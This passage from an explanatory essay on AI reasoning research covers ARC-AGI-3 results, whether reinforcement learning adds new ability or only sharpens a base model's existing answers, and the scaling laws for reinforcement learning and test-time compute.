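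Astra may have been trained on similar games. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial lookalikes, and ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones partly for this reason. Astra's improvement was uneven across other benchmarks. According to Pixel Magazine, Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks put it clearly in first place, but an index from the firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as Sol. This pattern fits targeted training, but it also fits a new ability that helps in unfamiliar games and adds little to results on tests of knowledge and coding.

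### Symbols that nobody built in

Astra's notes attracted attention because they looked like algebra. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2," a plan for moving two mechanisms that it identified by their color numbers. Other notes recorded positions, rules and which part of the screen controlled what. ARC Prize reports that Astra made up this shorthand as it played.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. He favors "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine such symbols with neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now creates and uses symbolic world models. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that OpenAI has said little about how the system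 works.

Marcus is partly right. Astra did far better than models that had failed to form a correct picture of the games, and it wrote its picture down in symbols. In a separate test where it could run code, it went further and wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. Astra could run its programs to see if they worked, whereas Chollet had complained in 2024 that o3 couldn't.

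But Marcus and the advocates of scaling also disagreed about where the symbols would come from. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no engineer gave Astra a notation or a symbolic reasoning module. The standard prompt contains little more than a statement that the model is playing a game and an instruction to win. In his essay, Sutton asks for systems that can make discoveries themselves instead of containing what we have discovered. A notation that a trained network invents during a game is a good example, though not a pure one, because Astra had presumably seen a great deal of algebra and code in pretraining.

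Marcus's record also makes it harder to claim that the whole program has been vindicated. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out," but two years later a generative model produced the symbols he had called for.

### Chollet revises his forecast

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. When ARC-AGI-3 came out two months later, Chollet expected a frontier model to master it in about a year, depending on how heavily developers targeted it, but Astra took about six months. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet has since moved his AGI forecast earlier because progress was twice as fast as he had expected.

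He has not concluded that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize explicitly does not claim it is. Since 2024, his criterion for AGI has been that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is already considering what its next benchmark should measure, including open-ended innovation.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever's case for new methods doesn't depend on ARC. He told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and described pretraining as one recipe that happened to scale well. Companies loved it because more data and compute gave predictable results, which made it a low-risk investment. Research offers no such guarantee, and he thinks the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas."

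Sutskever is unsure whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling. He first described a move from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, then said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." Reinforcement learning can use huge amounts of compute because the model learns very little from each long attempt, so he thinks it is better to ask whether there is a more productive way to use the compute.

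Sutskever's example is a value function, the running estimate of success that DeepSeek had found hard to train. Suppose a model spends a thousand steps on an approach to a math problem before finding that it leads nowhere. With a good value function, it could learn at that point to avoid the approach, without waiting for a grade on the final answer. Sutskever called DeepSeek's pessimism about value functions a "lack of faith in deep learning." Yet he also said that anything a model can do with a value function it can do without one, "just more slowly." By the matching test, then, a value function is equivalent to some finite multiple of compute and doesn't make anything new possible.

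He also argues that researchers can prove a new idea without the largest amounts of compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people showed that it worked with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. This puts him close to the view that a new method matters most when it can scale.

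Two days after press coverage of the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. The change was small, since he had already told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference.

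He thinks the ability to generalize is missing. He told Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people," and contrasted them with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Astra's results ten months later are some evidence against him. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and about half as many on average, in games that were new to both Astra and the human players. But that count leaves out Astra's training, which could include far more practice than any teenager gets. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people have to learn.

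## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what the base model had?

Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in 64 attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves the problem every time. The model now needs one sample instead of 64, which saves test-time compute on every later question, but it can't solve anything it couldn't solve before. If the base model would have failed a million times, however, no practical amount of sampling could replace the training, and reinforcement learning is a separate source of ability.

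Getting the right answer in one sample instead of 64 is still valuable, because most questions come without a program that can check which answer is right. Reinforcement learning uses an answer key during training so that the model doesn't need one later.

The difference between adding ability and bringing it out is also one of degree. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so it would solve almost any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. "Ability" therefore has to mean what a model can do in a feasible number of attempts, and researchers have mostly tested models with 100 to 1,000.

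### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, before and after training. Their main math tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions had learned from the math problem sets GSM8K and MATH, using the GRPO algorithm and a reward for correct answers only. The team sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six math benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on math problems with images.

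With one sample per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of samples, the base models caught up and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

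Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model." The table supports a slightly weaker claim. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so much of the loss in pass@256 came from continuing to train after most of the gain in pass@1.

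Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised a small model's whole curve. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation can add new reasoning while reinforcement learning can't. But R1 itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, on a far larger base model. The comparison shows that the small model could learn more from R1's outputs than from its own attempts, but it doesn't show where R1's ability came from.

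### How pass@1 can rise while pass@1000 falls

On a hypothetical benchmark, half the problems can be solved with algebra and half need a diagram. The base model usually tries algebra. It solves the algebra problems 20 percent of the time and the diagram problems 0.4 percent of the time. Training rewards algebra because it produces nearly all the right answers. Afterward, the model solves 60 percent of the algebra problems on the first attempt, but it tries a diagram so rarely that its success rate on the diagram problems drops to 0.05 percent.

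| Samples per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 66.5% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 69.7% |

The curves cross at 14 samples. Training rarely corrects the model's neglect of diagrams. The model answers each diagram problem in groups of eight, and in about 97 percent of these groups every answer is wrong, so the model learns nothing from them.

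*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. If one answer in eight is right, 256 samples would almost certainly include a right one already, so more training on that problem can't improve pass@256 and can only narrow the range of answers. In the paper's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through the MATH training set 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

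After the same training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost more problems than it gained. Chance explains some of this, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average will still fail 256 times in a row 60 percent of the time. A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, gives better evidence. They trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, so the training could only make those wrong answers less likely, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective instead and beat the base model's pass@k in seven of eight settings. The crossing curves are therefore partly a result of what standard training optimizes, and a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

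### Were the base models just guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one valid chain. On the AIME, the count was five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model.

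Such chains are hard to judge. The paper presents two of the base model's AIME solutions as correct, but one of them, about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object, contains two arithmetic mistakes. It gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73.

Still, guessing can't be the main explanation, because the curves also cross on programming benchmarks, where a program has to pass every test and a guess almost never would.

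### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers more likely, a sampling rule should be able to do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Calculating these probabilities for every possible answer is infeasible, so the method approximates them. The base model writes a block of text, then repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onward. The method accepts or rejects each rewrite using a formula that favors text with a higher probability under the base model. It uses no additional training and no answer key.

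These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single final answer:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often, takes no extra compute and accounts for two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. Power sampling gets close to the full gain but generates about nine times as many tokens. For this model and benchmark, reinforcement learning therefore reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of roughly nine, or somewhat more, since it still scored 3.7 points higher than power sampling.

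In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems, a harder set. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Power sampling brought no consistent gain, possibly in part because long answers more often became repetitive or ended without a result.

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4 percent of positions, and these substitutions recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright," the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent alone. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning but chose badly at a few points, and sharpening its existing preferences did not correct those choices. Even so, it solved 30.0 percent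 of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so with a perfect checker it would need fewer than 16 samples to match the trained model's single-answer accuracy.

Studies of what training changes inside the models have reached different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training altered the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that became associated with reasoning only during training, and presents them as new abilities. The features could also reflect behavior the base model was capable of but rarely showed.

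### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the answer key with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
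| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin flip contains no information about math, so whatever improved must have been in the model already. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can rise in one update. A 20 percent limit holds back rare tokens but never affects a token that already has a probability of 90 percent, because a 20 percent rise would take it above 100 percent. Random updates therefore favor habits the model already has.

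One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math was writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent. But if accuracy within each group had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin-flip reward, so something else must also have changed.

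Memorization may explain some of the gains from spurious rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to benchmark problems in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorized answers. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the models' training data, spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and real rewards did clearly better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that some of these gains look large because the base models were given poor prompts.

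Spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. The experiment is therefore a reason to be cautious about results from Qwen models, which much of this research uses, including most of the tests by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du. The experiment doesn't show that models learn nothing from real rewards.

Factual questions are a simpler case of bringing out what a model already has, because reasoning seldom produces a fact the model never learned. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made correct facts much easier to retrieve in a few attempts, but that this advantage over the base model shrank as the number of samples approached 256.

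### Were the runs too narrow and too small?

Nathan Lambert objected that Yue and colleagues had studied models trained only on MATH and GSM8K. In comments quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that these datasets are "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training." Yue agreed that companies such as OpenAI add other stages of training, which the study had left out on purpose.

ProRL, a project at Nvidia, tested much longer training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves on tasks where the base model does poorly, in this case two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

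*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including ProRL's second version. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" means answering before the token limit, "reliability" means being right more often once finished, and "reach" means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracts the reverse cases from reach, which removes much of the effect of chance.

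At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. The starting models could often solve these problems when given more tokens. In one comparison, they scored 44 percent with 4,000 tokens, while the trained models scored 68 percent, but the starting models reached 80 percent with 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, training mostly made them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Solving problems that the starting models could not solve never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5 percent of those wins held up.

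ProRL's second version gained on physics entirely by finishing more of its answers. Yang's tests included no letter puzzles, so this doesn't contradict the earlier ProRL result, but it suggests that the new ability didn't extend to physics. Yang's starting models could also already reason at length, mostly because they had learned from stronger reasoning models, which left reinforcement learning less to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that the starting point matters. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning applied directly to an unfinished base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after fine-tuning only sharpened the model's answers.

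Larger reinforcement learning runs have produced large gains in pass@1, but these could come from making correct answers the base model could already produce more likely. Mistral trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone and reports a boost of nearly 50 percent on the 2024 AIME. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters. A base model with unlimited attempts could beat that score by at most three points, which is too small a lead to matter much, so testing for new ability in models this strong requires harder problems.

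### Problems the base model never solves

Sun and colleagues built such a test from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the model must build a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

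Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because every answer received zero reward. The team first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and the finished model solved all of them.

A base model that fails 12,800 times in a row probably has an average success rate below 1 in 4,000. At that rate, it would need at least 12,000 attempts at a puzzle to have a 95 percent chance of solving it. For practical purposes, this is strong evidence of new ability, although the model is small and the puzzles are closely related. Partial credit was essential because it indicated how close the model was to a solution without showing it what to do.

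The skills transferred only partly. On programs that simulate bouncing balls, training on separate skills helped with harder versions and combinations, but helped much less with problems that required a different kind of idea. In math, *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target learned to reuse familiar pieces in arrangements they had never practiced.

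When partial credit isn't available, a stronger model can provide the first correct solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems that a model failed in 256 attempts or solved only rarely, gave the model 20 worked solutions from a stronger one, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. But training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation, so the gain can't all be credited to reinforcement learning.

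### Sharpening and discovery

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, try to reconcile these findings. They agree that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model when the training problems are narrow, the answers have to be short, and training rewards only the final answer. They think discovery happens when training teaches a model to chain skills it already has, such as attempting a step, checking it and trying again. This works if the model is better at checking than at solving.

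A simple calculation shows how much chaining can add. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. A single pass then succeeds about once in a million attempts. A model that reliably checks each step and repeats the wrong ones needs about 40 tries at individual steps, on average. The base model could already do every step, but sampling whole solutions independently would rarely produce a correct one.

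This would explain why the evidence for amplification comes mostly from short math problems, where one lucky answer can contain the whole solution. In longer tasks with feedback along the way, the base model may never overtake the trained one, even with many attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models to act over several turns in navigation and coding tasks. With three training algorithms, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of training might extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

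### Do the proofs of 2026 settle it?

Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A proof that long can't be a lucky guess, and Claude can't have recalled it from memory, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

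Anthropic has published no comparison with Claude's base model. The proof depended on pretraining, reinforcement learning, a lot of test-time compute, a proof checker and a mathematician's guidance, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. A fair test would give the base model the same software, checker, guidance and compute.

The base model very probably could not have written the whole proof in a feasible number of independent attempts. The proof is therefore good evidence that a finished system can produce solutions its base model could not have sampled whole. But the base model may have been able to write every individual step, and reinforcement learning may have taught Claude which steps to try, check and keep.

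## Do the returns to reinforcement learning and test-time compute follow regular laws?

Before spending millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, a developer wants to know how much it will improve the model. Scaling laws have made such forecasts possible for pretraining since 2020. For reasoning models, outsiders long had little more than charts like the two OpenAI published with o1, which had no numbers on their compute axes. The first large study came out in October 2025.

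### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how results change with reinforcement learning compute. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 math problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and, every 100 steps, had the model answer each of these 16 times. After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, the share of right answers followed an S-shaped curve:

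R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches however long training continues.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 64.5 percent, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of 10,909. To extrapolate to 100,000 GPU-hours, divide 10,909 by 100,000, which gives 0.109, and raise that to the power 1.70, which gives 0.023. The model should then have made 1/1.023, or 98 percent, of its total gain. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

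| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

If the model had started with a pass rate of 35 percent, for example, the curve would predict 62.4 percent after 50,000 GPU-hours and 63.8 percent after 100,000. The team continued the run to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction.

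This was an easier test than its size suggests, because the model had already made 93 percent of its gain when the forecast began. The team's other main forecasts, which extended runs from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours and from 16,000 to 45,000, also began after about 90 percent of the gain. Still, the leveling-off was not obvious from the data. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicts an eventual pass rate of 100 percent when fitted to the same part of the run. Starting that fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowers its prediction to 74 percent, while the ceiling of the S-shaped curve stays at 64.5 percent.

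However, you can't tell the ceiling from a short run. Most of the chess runs by Shen and colleagues stopped well before leveling off, and the researchers could estimate a ceiling for only one model size.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

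One of the largest improvements came from using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The extra precision helps because the chips that write answers and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this mismatch disturbs training. Changing the formula that limits each update also raised the ceiling substantially. Other choices, including how the algorithm normalizes advantages and whether it penalizes long answers, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

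Three changes to the finished recipe produced higher ceilings:

| Version | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

A developer with a small budget would have rejected the longer answers. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard version has made 79 percent of its total gain, while the version with longer answers has made only 18 percent of its total gain, which is slightly larger. Khatri and colleagues relate this to the bitter lesson, since a method that looks better with little compute can be worse with a lot.

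Whether a component affects the ceiling or only the speed appears to depend on the rest of the recipe, since a component that greatly improves a flawed recipe may add little to a sound one. Removing the precise arithmetic from the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model hardly moved the ceiling, although it had made a nine-point difference in the earlier version. No single removal changed the ceiling by more than the margin of error, about two points.

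These results support both sides of the argument over methods and scaling. Once developers settle on a recipe, reinforcement learning has predictable returns, as we would expect of a way to spend compute. But the early recipe would have leveled off at 52 percent however long it ran, so by the matching test no amount of reinforcement learning compute could have replaced the better arithmetic. Yet the arithmetic fix contains no knowledge of math and no new idea about reasoning, and ScaleRL combines existing techniques. Advocates of scaling can also point to the last row of the table, where the larger model overtook the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. A stronger base model is therefore another way to raise the ceiling.

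### How this differs from pretraining

Near its ceiling, the S-shaped curve becomes a power law with exponent B. With a B of 1.70, ten times the compute shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of 50. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.050 for pretraining, so the same increase lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The exponents describe different quantities, a pass rate and a loss, but they imply very different compute budgets. In the largest run, a hundredfold increase in compute, from about 1,100 GPU-hours to 110,000, takes the model from 2 to 98 percent of its gain, after which more compute on the same recipe can add little. Pretraining improves far more slowly but has kept improving over many more orders of magnitude.

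But pretraining is less regular on benchmarks than on loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale while the overall loss falls smoothly. They argue that no simple formula covers all these cases, and they trained a neural network to forecast task performance instead. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a standard S-shaped formula.

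At least for small models, pretraining loss predicts how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, so a developer can estimate the result before that training begins. Shen and colleagues found that ranking their chess models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score after reinforcement learning. The correlation rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with the most. They found the same pattern in math with 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

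### Dividing the compute within a run

Reinforcement learning compute isn't a single dial. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure it as the number of answers the model writes during training:

C = B_p × n × M

Here B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of answers to each problem, and M is the number of updates to the model. Suppose a developer has enough compute to generate about 1.64 million answers and uses 32 problems per batch. Generating 8 answers per problem allows 6,400 updates, while generating 512 allows only 100, but each of those 100 updates draws on much better information about what works.

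In experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models, the best number of answers per problem (n) rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. On problems that the base model already solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, the best n leveled off at about 512, and 2,048 did no better. The best n was smaller on problems that the base model almost never solved, because large groups of answers used much of the compute on problems where every answer was wrong. But larger groups found more of the rare solutions, so they helped when the goal was to solve each problem at least once in four attempts.

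The best number of answers per problem also depended on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 training problems, performance improved up to 512 answers per problem. With 500 problems, the best number was 256, and the model overfit at 512.

A developer who keeps n small and trains for longer will therefore hit a plateau that dividing the same compute differently would have avoided. Khatri and colleagues had found little difference between settings of n, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total number of answers per batch fixed. So some apparent limits on reinforcement learning may come from settings that suited smaller budgets.

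### Laws in video games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for regular returns outside language models. They trained agents from scratch on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of combat and dungeon exploration. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

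Average game scores were hard to extrapolate because points don't rise smoothly as an agent learns. The researchers therefore converted scores into chess-style ratings by treating each level as a contest that the higher-scoring agent wins. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. Lines fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP predicted win rates at ten times that compute with an error of about 6 percentage points. At 100 times that compute, both agents fell about 80 rating points short of the prediction, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate.

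The law researchers find depends partly on how they measure performance. They often find straight lines in games, where ratings have no maximum, and S-shaped curves in math, where pass rates can't exceed 100 percent.

In the Craftax results, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at three times that compute, and won again at 10^15. The researchers think the reversal happened when the agents learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting the enemies outside. In their explanation, replacing one skill with another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that any single scaling law covers all reinforcement learning. Yet by following the trend they found, they raised the Craftax record from 20.6 to 54.0 percent with an algorithm from 2016, a result Sutton could cite in support of his view.

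### Ord's exchange rate

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning is a poor way to use compute compared with longer answers. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's charts of scores on the AIME math exam:

| What increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
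| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

If a score rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the compute. At 15 points, it takes 10,000 times. Rounding the rate matters, since at 16.5 points it takes about 4,300 times. OpenAI's later models fit the pattern. After a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

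Ord then estimates how much more compute it would take to match a step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. He takes that to be worth 1,000 times more test-time compute, and doubles the orders of magnitude to get a million times more reinforcement learning. The conversion to test-time compute is the weakest part of the argument. The 15-to-10 rate that Jones measured in Hex gives 225 instead of 1,000, which reduces the reinforcement learning estimate from a million to about 50,000.

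Ord's point about cost is stronger. When reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by only 9 percent. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling."

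### Do the gains come from longer answers?

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by teaching models to use longer answers. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably based on. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard math problems. Six of those points came from better performance at the same answer length, and 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long.

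Critics reply that reasoning models beat their base models even with thinking turned off, and Anson Ho and Arden Berg attribute about half of the gain to training and about half to thinking time. Ord answers that turning thinking off doesn't hold output length constant, since Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the earlier model.

Ord is right about the comparison, but the 28 points came from training as well as extra tokens. In DeepSeek's test, extra tokens barely helped GPT-4o, which had not had this training. For the same reason, the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute can't hold everywhere. If it did, a model with almost no reinforcement learning could match o3 just by writing 100 times as much. Ord accepts that training made the longer answers useful, but he is concerned that companies have to pay for them on every question.

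Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer answers often give better value on tasks a model can already solve, but disputes two other parts of the argument.

The first is the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points read from charts and on OpenAI's early algorithms. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm. Doubling the slope would cut the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold, and the gap Ord describes between the two kinds of compute would disappear. The experiments show how much the algorithm can matter, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't establish the slope for today's models.

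Readers of Ord's essay suggested that the slope might also be low because a model's answers get longer during training, so each step uses more compute than the last. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which could halve the slope. Developers could then improve the slope by controlling answer length.

The other dispute is over how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, so the same result cost about a third as much, even with a higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two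 years later. Falling costs answer Ord's worry for abilities that already exist, but the newest ones would still be expensive at first.

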